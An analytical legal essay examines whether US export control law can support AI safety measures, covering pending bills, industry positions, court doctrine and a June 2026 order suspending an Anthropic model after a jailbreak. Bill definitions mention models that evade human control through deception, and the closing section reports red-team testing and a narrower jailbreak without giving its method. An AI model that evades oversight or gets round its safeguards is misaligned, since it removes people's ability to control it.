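Companies that sell chips and computing services also oppose wider controls, and they have money at stake. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, would have limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy, and therefore Nvidia's sales. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia blasts Biden’s new AI restrictions as ‘misguided’*, Nvidia called the rule a "200+ page regulatory morass" drafted in secret, and argued that it would waste America's technological lead by "attempting to rig market outcomes".

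O'Bagy, who leads AI policy at the technology trade group TechNet, writes that the location tracking in the proposed Chip Security Act would raise costs and create privacy and security problems. Bills on remote access would require cloud providers to identify users and spot false locations across global networks, which she considers technically difficult at scale. She also says that Chinese officials and business leaders have openly credited US restrictions with speeding up their own chip industry. In her view, BIS already has enough authority and needs money, technical staff and better enforcement tools. Her position would spare TechNet's members new duties, though people with no such interest also think BIS is short of resources.

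The industry is divided. In March 2025 Anthropic asked the government to lower the number of H100s that middle-tier countries could buy without a license, because it saw a smuggling risk, Export Compliance Daily reported in *AI Firm Calls on Trump to Tighten Chip Controls Conditions* (2025). It also wanted more money for BIS. Anthropic has a commercial interest in tighter limits, since it sells models rather than chips and the limits would hold back foreign competitors. In a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), national security professionals opposed the sale of Nvidia's H20 to China, arguing that the chip, which Nvidia had designed to get around the controls, was a powerful aid to Chinese AI and a threat to America's military edge.

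William Reinsch, who once ran export controls at the Commerce Department, opposes both strict controls and unrestricted sales in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*. He agrees with industry that strict controls cut off revenue that companies need for their next products and push buyers toward foreign suppliers, as he says happened with night-vision equipment, commercial satellites, high-performance computers and encryption. But he thinks that if companies sell freely, the technology will end up in China and Russia one way or another, which matters more now that the United States has a capable rival. He would prefer that America "run faster".

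That may be good advice for a country that wants to stay ahead. It does not help people who want to limit how far anyone, including American companies, develops AI, and who would see a faster race as a loss. But industry's warning about Chinese chips matters most to them, because a worldwide limit that works by withholding American chips lasts only until other countries can make enough good ones. If O'Bagy is right, every control that the United States imposes now for commercial or military advantage makes that happen sooner.

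## The view that Congress must change the statute first

Phillips-Robins and Rozenshtein both wanted Congress, not the Commerce Department, to decide when the government may stop an AI model. Some members of Congress had been trying since 2024 to give BIS that power. They and their supporters like export law's tools, such as licenses and heavy penalties, but doubt that the 2018 Act lets BIS use them on an AI model, or on chips that a foreign customer rents without taking delivery. Others who want legislation worry less about whether the power exists than about how officials might abuse it.

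### The ENFORCE Act

In May 2024 four members of the House, two from each party, introduced the *ENFORCE Act* (2024), which would have amended ECRA to cover AI systems themselves. Michael McCaul, then chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, led them.

Section 2 of the bill defines an AI system as any software or hardware implementation of AI, including model weights. A *covered* system is one that performs very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security and foreign policy. The bill gives three examples: a system that makes it much easier for experts or amateurs to design or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; one that automatically finds and exploits software flaws across a wide range of targets; and one that evades human control or oversight "through means of deception or obfuscation". Current weapons controls do not cover this last danger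 when no weapons project is involved.

The definition still covers a model after its developer adds safeguards. It also covers a system that someone could foreseeably modify to have the dangerous ability, or one that closely resembles models in which such abilities appeared unexpectedly. BIS could therefore have acted before anyone demonstrated the danger. But the bill required Commerce to replace this interim definition within a year, after consulting the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, and did not require the department to keep loss of control on the list.

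Section 3 would have let the President control Americans' activities anywhere in the world related to covered AI systems or to other emerging and foundational technologies that officials had identified as essential to national security.

Section 4 would let the President require an American person or company to get a license before exporting a covered system, even if ECRA did not otherwise control it. That wording might reach weights that a developer had already published, although the First Amendment problem from the encryption cases would remain. The President could also require a license for "other activities that may support" the design, development, production or use of a covered system. Read literally, this clause would let the government require licenses for making dangerous models inside the United States, even with no foreign buyer and no export. It would cover, for example, a company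 that trains a covered model in Iowa for American customers. A court might well limit the clause to the foreign threats that the rest of ECRA addresses, which are the only threats the sponsors discussed.

Section 5 updated a cross-reference in the emergency powers law that underlies most sanctions, replacing a repealed export statute with ECRA.

A House Foreign Affairs Committee summary explains why the sponsors thought the bill was necessary. BIS could stop sales of the most advanced chips, but it lacked "clear legal authority" over transfers of the AI systems that companies build with them. A leading American company could therefore sell its most powerful system to China without applying for a license. BIS also could not stop American researchers from working in Chinese laboratories on systems capable of advancing bioweapons. The committee suggested that the new power would let BIS require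 American laboratories to carry out security checks before working with laboratories linked to the Chinese military.

The complaint about sales is the weaker of the two. In 2024 a company could sell model weights to China without a license because BIS had not put weights on the control list. BIS listed them eight months later, in the AI Diffusion Rule, without a new statute. The complaint about researchers is harder to answer because ECRA lets BIS control only certain categories of activity by Americans, such as work on weapons programs and support for foreign military or intelligence services. An American who improves a private Chinese company's general-purpose model may fall outside all of these categories, even if the model later turns out to be good at designing pathogens.

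The committee approved the bill by 43 votes to 3 on 22 May 2024, and LegiScan's *US HB8315* lists no action after that. The Biden administration gave technical help with the bill, but Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council declined to say whether the White House supported it, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House, Congress Collaborating on AI Export Control Bill*. The software industry opposed the bill. The trade association SIIA (2024) told the committee that the government's AI Safety Institute was the right place to review such models, and objected to treating them like encryption software. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

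### The Remote Access Security Act

The next bill dealt with a narrower gap, remote access to chips. A Chinese company that cannot buy an H100 can rent one in a data center abroad, and BIS had long advised that renting out computing capacity is not an export. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, told Congress that "physical export controls" do not apply to remote access, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The House passed an earlier version of his bill in 2024 (Akin, *Remote Access Bill Passes House*), but the Senate did not act on it. Lawler introduced a new version in 2025, and the House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026).

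The House text mainly inserts the words "remote access" next to "export, reexport" and "in-country transfer" throughout ECRA, in the statement of policy, the President's powers, the licensing provisions, the penalties and the enforcement powers. BIS could then require a license for remote access to a machine much as it does for shipping one, and punish a company that provided access without a license. Commerce would have to keep two congressional committees informed of any rules it planned, including the risk they addressed and their likely effect on the economy, but would not need the committees' approval.

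In December 2025, a bipartisan group of senators led by Dave McCormick introduced a bill with the same name and a much narrower definition of remote access.

| | House text | Senate text |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Anything under US jurisdiction through ECRA | Only items on the Commerce Control List |
| Users | Any foreign person, even one inside the United States | Governments, companies and individuals of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, connecting from outside the United States |
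| Services | Any network connection | Rented computing infrastructure |
| Risk | Use that "could pose" a serious risk | Use that "has demonstrated" a serious risk |
| Expiry | None | 10 years after enactment |

Whether the law would reach AI models depends on which services it covers (see the row on services). The industry distinguishes between renting bare machines (infrastructure), renting machines with tools already set up for building software (a platform), and using a finished program, such as a chatbot, over the internet (software). *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, concludes that the House text appears to cover finished software and so would give BIS clear authority over access to American models. The Senate text would not give BIS that authority. IAPS thinks the Senate text is too narrow even for chips, because a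 company barred from renting bare machines could train the same model on a managed platform, and it recommends adding platforms. IAPS estimates that renting has raised China's supply of advanced computing power by about 60 percent, if reports that China rents the equivalent of 670,000 H100s are right.

The Senate text lists training a model that evades human control as an example of a serious risk, in words close to those of the ENFORCE Act. That would write a safety aim into export law, but only for models trained by Chinese, Russian, Iranian or North Korean customers. The provision would also apply only after the Commerce Secretary found that the use of the chips had "demonstrated" the danger. People who fear an irreversible accident would prefer the House's wording, "could pose".

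The House text also covers remote access on a "negligent" basis, although it leaves the standard of proof for crimes unchanged. Nvidia has warned its customers that the bill could expose them and Nvidia to legal action if Chinese companies use their data centers, according to a CNBC report summarized in Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers*. The Cloud Security Act, a milder bill from June 2026, would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to Commerce, IANS reported in *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026).

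As of mid-November 2026, both texts had gone to the Senate Banking Committee, and the Senate had passed neither. Commerce issued its own remote-access rule that month without waiting for Congress. Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Chip controls in the defense bill

The provisions most likely to become law before then are in the annual defense authorization bill. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that in early December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to add three chip measures to the final text. The measures were not yet law, and the White House could still lobby for changes, but Congress has passed a defense authorization bill every year for half a century.

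The AI OVERWATCH Act would put a license requirement for advanced chips into ECRA itself. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* notes that Commerce can now block or allow such sales without consulting Congress. The bill would give Congress a larger role in reviewing changes. It is unclear how long the ban on sales to China would last. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, described a revised text as banning the most advanced chips permanently, while Eastland reported a ban of at least 18 months on chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation ahead of the H200. McCormick backed provisions in the bill to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips remotely in overseas data centers. The purpose of his own bill may therefore become law through this one, but without the House's wider coverage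 of software.

The Chip Security Act would direct Commerce to require some means of tracking the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad. Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had called such tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Then, in the week of the Senate hearing on Nvidia's export compliance, the company announced that it would require some foreign cloud companies to use its own tracking software. The MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking machines, would have the administration negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan and then impose controls directly on their companies. Late in the process, lawmakers softened the bill by replacing a ban on those companies servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement to get US permission.

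A similar attempt, the GAIN AI Act, failed a year earlier. It would have given American companies priority to buy AI chips before sellers could ship them to China. Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support, and it was dropped from the 2025 defense bill. The politics changed after investigators looked into Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. By November 2026 the White House had added language on overseas data centers to the OVERWATCH bill, though The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the administration had not endorsed any of the three proposals.

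Those who distrust executive discretion can point to the licenses Commerce approved when the decision was its alone. Citing licensing records that a House committee chairman released in November, Lau and colleagues report that Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026. None had shipped by then. A statutory ban would stop the administration from trading those licenses for something else.

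These bills would do less for safety than for competition with China. None of them would limit how much computing power an American company may use. Chip tracking comes closest to what researchers want for an international agreement, because countries cannot check each other's compliance with a limit on computing power unless they can find the chips. The Chip Security Act would require tracking to keep chips from being diverted to countries such as China, and it could impose new compliance costs on chipmakers such as Nvidia. A later agreement could use the same tracking.

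### A law written for the purpose

A bill that amends export law still ties the government's power to foreigners, which Rozenshtein thinks is a poor way to control a model. The weights fit most easily into the existing rules, but people who use a model over the internet never receive them. A control on weights would fall mainly on the developer's foreign employees, possibly including the researchers needed to fix the flaw that worried the government. Even if Anthropic persuaded Commerce to withdraw the June letter, he wrote, the country would still have to decide whether, and under what circumstances, to license frontier AI.

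On 10 June, two days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay that models should undergo mandatory third-party testing. Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models* quotes him as writing that the government "should have the power to block or deter deployment" of models found to "present unacceptable risks". He also asked for protection against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions.

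Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) sets out how this might work. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up any of the other three. Within six months of enactment, they would have to engage an independent evaluator to review their unredacted risk reports and publish the review.

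Legislators could combine the framework's options for blocking a model. A government agency could act if the developer had not published the required reports, if its evaluator was unqualified, was not independent, or had too little time or access, or if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could seek fines or a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrected the problem. In extreme cases, it could seek limits on models already in use.

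To prevent abuse, Congress could make the agency go to court for any of these remedies. If a catastrophe seemed imminent, the agency could impose a restriction before going to court, but it would expire after a set period unless a court upheld it. Congress could also allow the agency to act only on the listed violations, not on its own view of the risk. The agency would have to hold equally capable models to the same standard, and developers could seek expedited court review.

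Under the strictest of these options, the June order could not have happened as it did. One company's report of a jailbreak is not on the list of violations, so the agency would have needed an assessment that found a significant risk despite the safeguards. It would then have had to take its case to a judge and apply the same test to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, on which R Street says the jailbreak also worked. Unlike export law, the framework would also cover loss of control of an American model with no foreigner involved. But it regulates release, not training, so a developer could keep building a model it is not allowed to sell.

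Anthropic has an interest in such a law. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of seeking strict rules to lock in its own dominance, or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. The framework exempts smaller developers, which is some evidence against the first charge, although a rival that grew past the thresholds would face costs that Anthropic had already paid. After the June order, the company also had an obvious reason to favor court review and equal treatment. Those safeguards would also protect its competitors, and they address much of Cato's complaint.

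Eight days before Anthropic, OpenAI proposed a weaker version in which an outside evaluator would assess models but could not block them, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The institute points out that OpenAI's plan depends on assessors and threshold definitions that mostly do not exist yet. Anthropic concedes that mature independent evaluation doesn't exist either, so its plan would be slow to start even if Congress passed it immediately.

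Congress has not come close to passing such a change. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a bill on AI safety reporting, to add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. They also report that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for the government to have authority to halt the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks. Democrats will control both chambers from January.

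### Does asking for authority concede that it is missing?

Any company that challenges an AI export order in court is likely to quote the sponsors of these bills. McCaul said that BIS "lacks the clear legal authority" to control exports of AI systems, according to Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *AI Export Controls Act Clears House Committee*. Rozenshtein similarly reads the House vote in January, when 369 members voted to give BIS more authority, as a sign that members thought existing law did not reach foreign use of American software over the internet.

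Supporters of the ENFORCE Act replied that Congress often legislates to remove a doubt. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The ENFORCE Act Secures America's AI Leadership in the Race Against China* maintains that the bill imposed no new controls and only settled that BIS's authority extends to model weights. Johnson, Galan and colleagues, lawyers writing about the bill for clients, thought BIS "arguably lacks" authority over AI systems, but they also described the bill as clarifying that authority. An agency may reasonably prefer a clear statute to the risk of losing a lawsuit.

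Statements by legislators in 2024 or 2026 are also weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018, and courts are usually wary of using a later failed bill to interpret an older statute. But they sometimes consider such bills. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court ruled against the Environmental Protection Agency partly because Congress had repeatedly rejected programs like the one the agency had adopted on its own.

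The reply is most convincing for weights, since BIS listed them in 2025 under the existing Act, though no court ruled on that rule. It is less convincing for remote access, where the doubt comes from BIS's own published advice as well as from members of Congress. A judge would want to know why the agency had changed its position.

A new statute could also leave BIS with less authority than it now claims. If Congress adopted the Senate's definition, a developer could argue that legislators had considered remote access, covered rented machines and deliberately left out finished software. A later administration that wanted to cut off foreign access to a dangerous model would have a weaker case than Lutnick had in June. IAPS would prefer that Congress address software services explicitly and specify what BIS may and may not control.

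## Whether the statute's purposes include safety

Congress would have less need of those bills if the 2018 Act already covered safety. Section 4811 of title 50 of the U.S. Code sets out the Act's purposes in an eleven-paragraph statement of policy. Section 4812 directs the President to control exports to carry out that policy, and section 4813 gives the Commerce Department powers to do so, such as requiring licenses. A control therefore needs a purpose that fits section 4811, where the word "safety" does not appear. "National security" appears often, but the Act's definitions, in section 4801 (2018), do not define it, which leaves officials and judges a good deal of room to interpret it.

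### Hostile use

The statute's text easily covers preventing hostile use of AI. The purposes in paragraph (2)(A) include controlling items for use in spreading weapons of mass destruction, in terrorism, in military programs that could threaten the United States or its allies, and in activities "undertaken specifically to cause" serious disruption of critical infrastructure. This list covers using a model to design a pathogen or shut down a power grid, whether or not the user works for a government. Section 4813 requires Commerce to refuse a license for any American's activity that would make a "material contribution" to a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon or a missile.

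The word "specifically" limits this purpose to deliberate harm. A model that crashes a power grid because its operators have lost control of it does the same damage as a hacker, but nobody intended it.

### Accidents and loss of control

The Act's purposes best support controls meant to prevent accidents abroad. Suppose a company in a friendly country wants to buy 50,000 American chips to train a model that it couldn't contain if the model misbehaved. If the model spread and attacked computers in the United States, most people would call that a threat to national security. BIS could also cite paragraph (2)(D), which covers carrying out American foreign policy, "including" the protection of human rights and the promotion of democracy. The word "including" suggests that Congress did not mean to limit foreign policy to those two examples.

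The case is much weaker when the same accident could happen in the United States. A laboratory that trains an unsafe model for American customers exports nothing. Section 4812 lets the President control some activities of Americans even without an export, but only those relating to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles, certain foreign nuclear projects, and foreign military, security or intelligence services. BIS could restrict what the laboratory shares with its foreign employees, but the Americans on the team could continue the work without them.

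Commerce can also require information from American and foreign companies, and in principle it could make safety testing a condition of a license to send model weights abroad. But section 4813 limits the power to demand information to what is "necessary to carry out" the Act, so a request for safety test results on a purely domestic model would face the same objection.

### Slowing all frontier development

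Using the Act to slow frontier AI everywhere, including in the United States, would conflict with its text. Under paragraph (3), national security requires American leadership in science and technology, and officials must continually evaluate how their controls affect that leadership. Section 4812 directs the President to "maintain the leadership of the United States" in research and manufacturing. The Act can support slowing foreign laboratories, because paragraph (2)(B) includes preserving America's military superiority, but that does not address the concern that American laboratories are also moving too fast.

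Paragraph (11) makes this problem harder to avoid, because it allows the government to use its authority "only in furtherance of all of the objectives" in the other ten paragraphs. Taken literally, that would rule out almost every control. A ban on selling police equipment to a repressive government protects human rights, but it does nothing for the American defense industry or for cooperation among NATO forces, which are also on the list. A more workable reading is that officials must consider every objective and not work against any. Even on that reading, a control designed to slow American companies would probably fail, because it would directly oppose paragraph (3).

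### Carrying out an international agreement

Two clauses bear on international agreements. Paragraph (1) allows controls needed to fulfill the country's "declared international obligations", wording that Congress took from the Export Administration Act of 1979. Paragraph (2)(E) is broader and covers "obligations and commitments under international agreements and arrangements", including multilateral export control regimes. These regimes are groups of supplier countries that agree on lists of items to control, and the Wassenaar Arrangement is probably the best known. Their members' commitments are political and not legally binding.

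Since Congress counted those regimes, a non-binding accord on AI should qualify under paragraph (2)(E). A challenger could reply that a political promise is not an "obligation" under paragraph (1). But paragraph (1) also permits controls that significantly further American foreign policy, and an accord the President had signed and announced would be strong evidence of that policy, so the government probably would not have to wait for the Senate to approve a treaty.

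It could carry out only part of such an agreement. Suppose the United States, China and several other countries agreed not to train any model with more than 10²⁷ operations, and to sell advanced chips only to countries that allow inspections. BIS could write the rule on chip sales under its existing powers. It could not stop an American company from breaking the training limit inside the United States, because nothing leaves the country and section 4812 does not list the training of general-purpose models. Congress would have to pass a separate law to enforce that limit.

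### Costs, necessity and notice

The Act also limits how the government pursues a permitted purpose. Under paragraph (1), the government may use export controls "only after full consideration" of their effect on the American economy, and only to the extent necessary. A worldwide limit on computing power would cost American chipmakers a great deal of business, and officials would have to consider that first. However, the Act sets no maximum for these losses, so officials may consider them and still decide to accept them.

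Necessity may be the harder test for a control that the United States imposes alone. Paragraph (6) states that such controls are generally less effective when the item is "widely available from foreign sources" and recommends using them only to protect specific American interests. Section 4813 requires Commerce to set up a process to assess foreign availability. *Out of Control*, a *Chicago Journal of International Law* article on the Foreign Direct Product Rule, interprets these provisions as requiring unilateral controls to be narrowly targeted and to balance security against American economic interests. It finds that the Entity List increasingly fails to meet either requirement.

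Hoefer's incremental-risk test is similar, but the Act counts only foreign sources. Anthropic could not have relied on paragraph (6) by pointing out that an American competitor's model had the same weakness.

The statute's text also partly supports Cato's complaint about secret rules. Paragraph (8) says the export control system must be "transparent, predictable, and timely", but it also calls for flexibility to deal with new threats. Section 4813 of the U.S. Code expressly lets Commerce tell people "individually by specific notice" that they need a license. A private letter is therefore a lawful form of control, even if a particular letter is objectionable.

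Section 4813 also bars using ECRA to restrict exports that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act protects. These include "informational materials" such as publications and films, and a developer might argue that a chatbot's answers qualify too.

### The test for emerging technologies

Section 4817 of the U.S. Code, *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*, is one of the provisions Commerce cited in its June 2026 order to Anthropic. It sets out a process, led by the President, in which Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and other agencies identify technologies that are "essential to the national security of the United States".

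The word "essential" fits safety concerns poorly because it describes something the country needs. Frontier AI probably qualifies as essential, since the military and intelligence agencies want it so much. But a training method that tended to produce deceptive models would be dangerous to everyone, including its users, and it is hard to see why that danger would make it essential.

The agencies must draw on several kinds of information, some of it classified, and weigh the effects of a control at home and abroad. They must also give the public notice and a chance to comment, which BIS can skip for most of its rules. Once they identify a technology, Commerce must set controls on it. With some exceptions, it must at least require a license for exports to any country under a US embargo, including an arms embargo, so exports to China would need a license.

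Commerce can start with interim controls, for example by "informing a person that a license is required". Section 4817 applies these controls to technology "identified pursuant to" the interagency process. A company that received a letter before that process took place could argue that the process had to come first. Commerce could answer that section 4813 separately authorizes individual notices and does not require the process. A copy of the U.S. Code checked in April 2026 lists no amendment to section 4817 since 2018.

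The section also requires the State Department to propose that the relevant multilateral regimes control the technology too. If a regime has not done so after three years, the responsible agency may decide whether national security justifies continuing the US control alone. Three years is a long time in AI, but the United States can act in the meantime.

### Shirts, spyware and police equipment

The government has long used export controls for purposes other than military rivalry. It restricts police equipment, such as restraints, under the "crime control" heading in the regulations, largely to keep repressive governments from using it. It now controls many AI chips under another heading, "regional stability". BIS has also put companies on the Entity List over human rights, including the Israeli spyware maker NSO Group.

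The courts have considered one of these human rights listings closely. In July 2020 Commerce added Changji Esquel Textile to the Entity List after concluding that its spinning mill in Xinjiang used forced labor by Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities. Changji denied this and sued. Global Labor Justice's *D.C. Circuit Court Upholds Commerce Dept. Sanctions Against Luxury Shirt Maker* describes the case as the first challenge to using the Entity List for human rights.

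Section 4813 directs Commerce to list foreign parties who are a threat under paragraph (2)(A) of the policy statement, which covers weapons, terrorism, military programs and infrastructure. Human rights appear only in paragraph (2)(D), so Changji's main argument was that Commerce could not list anyone for human rights abuses.

In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022), the D.C. Circuit rejected the argument that Commerce cannot put companies on the Entity List for human rights abuses. It relied on the last item in section 4813's list of powers, which lets Commerce take "any other action as is necessary" to carry out the Act, as long as no law prohibits it. The court reasoned that protecting human rights is one of the Act's purposes, so listing an abuser helps carry out the Act, and that nothing in the Act prohibits such a listing.

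Changji also pointed to a pending bill that would have added human rights abuses to paragraph (2)(A), and argued that Congress would not need the bill if Commerce already had the power. The court answered that the bill would settle the dispute and make an optional listing compulsory. It added that what Congress does after passing a law is not a legitimate guide to the law's meaning. The government could give the same answers to a company that quoted McCaul on the ENFORCE Act.

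*Changji Esquel* gives limited support to a safety measure. The judges were deciding whether to block the listing while the case went on, and held only that Changji was unlikely to win. They could also rely on the words "human rights" in the statute, which has no similar words about accidents. The government would have to present accident prevention as foreign policy, which would be easier if the President had already made it a public aim of American diplomacy.

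The precedents are also limited because in each one the government objected to something that people abroad were doing or might do. The 1979 Act, in the U.S. Code (2011), included a domestic purpose, to protect the economy from an "excessive drain of scarce materials". Congress left that purpose out of section 4811 and included no other domestic aim, though it knew how to write one into export law.

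### What BIS has said its AI rules are for

BIS has kept its public reasons within the traditional purposes, and all of them concern things that people would do with AI on purpose. When it announced the chip rules of October 2022, it said that China used such items to build advanced military systems, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 rested on broader fears, including that models would help people make weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks and run mass surveillance. BIS justified the remote-access rule of November 2026 by the risk that restricted chips, or access to them, would reach China.

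Officials seem to know which purposes are easiest to defend under export control law. The Biden administration used the Defense Production Act, rather than export control law, to get reports from American developers. Even Lutnick's June 2026 letter to Anthropic cited foreign military-intelligence users, not the jailbreak.

The government has been bolder in using ECRA to raise money. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises Congress, describes an arrangement for selling certain AI chips to China that combines a 25 percent import tariff with a license rule under ECRA. The rule requires the chips to undergo a security review in the United States. Because the chips are made in Taiwan, the review brings them into the country, where the government can collect the tariff. If ECRA can support that arrangement, it can probably also support a control on chips for a foreign laboratory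 with dangerous practices, since that control would address a danger and not just raise revenue.

### How a court would judge a stretched purpose

A seller might sue if BIS refused chips to a foreign laboratory purely because it feared an accident. Most people who sue a federal agency rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges set aside arbitrary or unlawful decisions, but Section 4821 of ECRA exempts most of what BIS does from that Act. The President must notify two congressional committees before changing the EAR and explain the reasons, but this requirement does not expressly cover letters to single companies.

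The seller could still bring a constitutional claim, or claim that BIS had acted *ultra vires* (beyond its legal powers). An *ultra vires* claim is very hard to win. Under the test in *Changji Esquel*, the seller must show that the agency plainly exceeded its powers and violated a specific prohibition that is "clear and mandatory". An ordinary mistake in reading the statute is not enough, and judges do not review the agency's facts or the quality of its explanation. They also give the executive branch extra deference on foreign affairs and national security. The D.C. Circuit has called such a claim "essentially a Hail Mary pass". *Out of Control* describes challenges in American courts as "relative long shots".

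Paragraph (11) is probably the seller's best argument, because "only" sounds like a prohibition. The court in *Changji Esquel* did not discuss the paragraph, and it upheld a listing that served one objective without asking about the other nine. Since the paragraph has more than one plausible reading, a judge could easily find that it is not a clear enough prohibition.

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference, under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. That has weakened many agencies, but it matters less for BIS, because the ruling rested on the Administrative Procedure Act, from which ECRA exempts BIS, and because the *ultra vires* test was already harder on challengers than *Chevron*. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Court described *ultra vires* review as very narrow. A challenger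 could still argue that judges who no longer defer to agencies elsewhere should be less willing to do so here.

The bigger threat to an ambitious safety measure is the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency claiming a power of great economic and political importance to point to clear authorization from Congress. The latest test of the doctrine was *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, which the Supreme Court decided on 20 February 2026. President Trump had imposed tariffs on nearly every country under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president "regulate" imports in an emergency. The Court held, six to three, that the Act does not authorize tariffs.

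Only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine. Chief Justice Roberts, joined by Justices Gorsuch and Barrett, stressed that no president had used the emergency law for tariffs in its half century and that the sums at stake were enormous. He saw no exception to the doctrine for tariffs just because they involve foreign affairs. The other three in the majority thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough, and the three dissenters would have made an exception for foreign affairs. Roberts left open whether the doctrine applies to other foreign affairs powers, writing "whatever may be said of other powers that implicate foreign affairs".

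Commentators disagree about what the Supreme Court's tariff ruling means for the major questions doctrine. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) argues that the doctrine now looks "more tenuous". Mondaq's *Supreme Court's Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* says that foreign affairs is "not a safe harbor" and that challengers can now use the doctrine against export restrictions. An article in Lawfare, a legal publication, applies Justice Gorsuch's approach to civilian export controls. The first step is to ask whether the President would have any constitutional power over the subject without the statute. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, so a president who lost on ECRA's text might have little other authority to rely on.

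A worldwide limit on chip sales would be novel and expensive, two of the features that troubled Roberts. But ECRA expressly lets the government refuse exports, and presidents have used that power for decades, whereas the emergency law never mentions tariffs. A rule requiring American laboratories to get a license before training a large model in the United States would be much more vulnerable to legal challenge, because it would be just as novel and the statute has no comparable language to support it.

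It is also unclear how the major questions doctrine would fit with *ultra vires* review. The doctrine requires the government to show clear authorization, while *ultra vires* review requires the challenger to show a clear prohibition. Because ECRA is silent on accidents, the government would lose under the doctrine but win under *ultra vires* review. The tariff ruling does not settle which test would control, because it concerned a statute without ECRA's exemption.

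The government could improve its chances in court by choosing carefully which clause it cites. Moloney (2025), in a law review comment, urges the interagency committee that runs the Entity List to cite the specific provisions of ECRA behind its national security concerns. That advice is especially useful for a safety measure, because an order that cited only the danger of the model would invite a court to ask where Congress had mentioned that danger. An order that cited paragraph (2)(E) and an announced international accord would be hard to challenge.

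## Whether using an AI model counts as an export

Even a control with a lawful purpose must apply to a transaction. The EAR cover exports, reexports and in-country transfers, and releases of technology to foreigners inside the United States. No court has decided whether asking an AI model a question over the internet and reading the answer counts as any of these. In June 2026 the Commerce Department acted as though it does when it issued an order to Anthropic. That order was the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's client alert *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

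### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Greenberg Traurig explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable 5 has extra safeguards, and Anthropic lifted some of them for the much smaller group to which it offered Mythos 5. The company had already warned that Mythos was good at hacking.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), testers from the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private organizations spent thousands of hours in total attacking the public version's safeguards before the launch. None found a "universal" jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of hacking skills. Anthropic expected that somebody eventually would, so it monitored use of the model and kept customer data for 30 days to investigate attacks.

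Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, reportedly found a narrower jailbreak within days. Fortune (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials, who sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking skills of every company's frontier models. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called senior officials on the Thursday evening and Friday morning. Officials then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model.

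Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required an "individually-validated license" before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of either model, including deemed exports, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* notes that the requirement would last until BIS sent another letter. The law firm Spencer Fane writes in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic switched off both models worldwide and left its older ones running.

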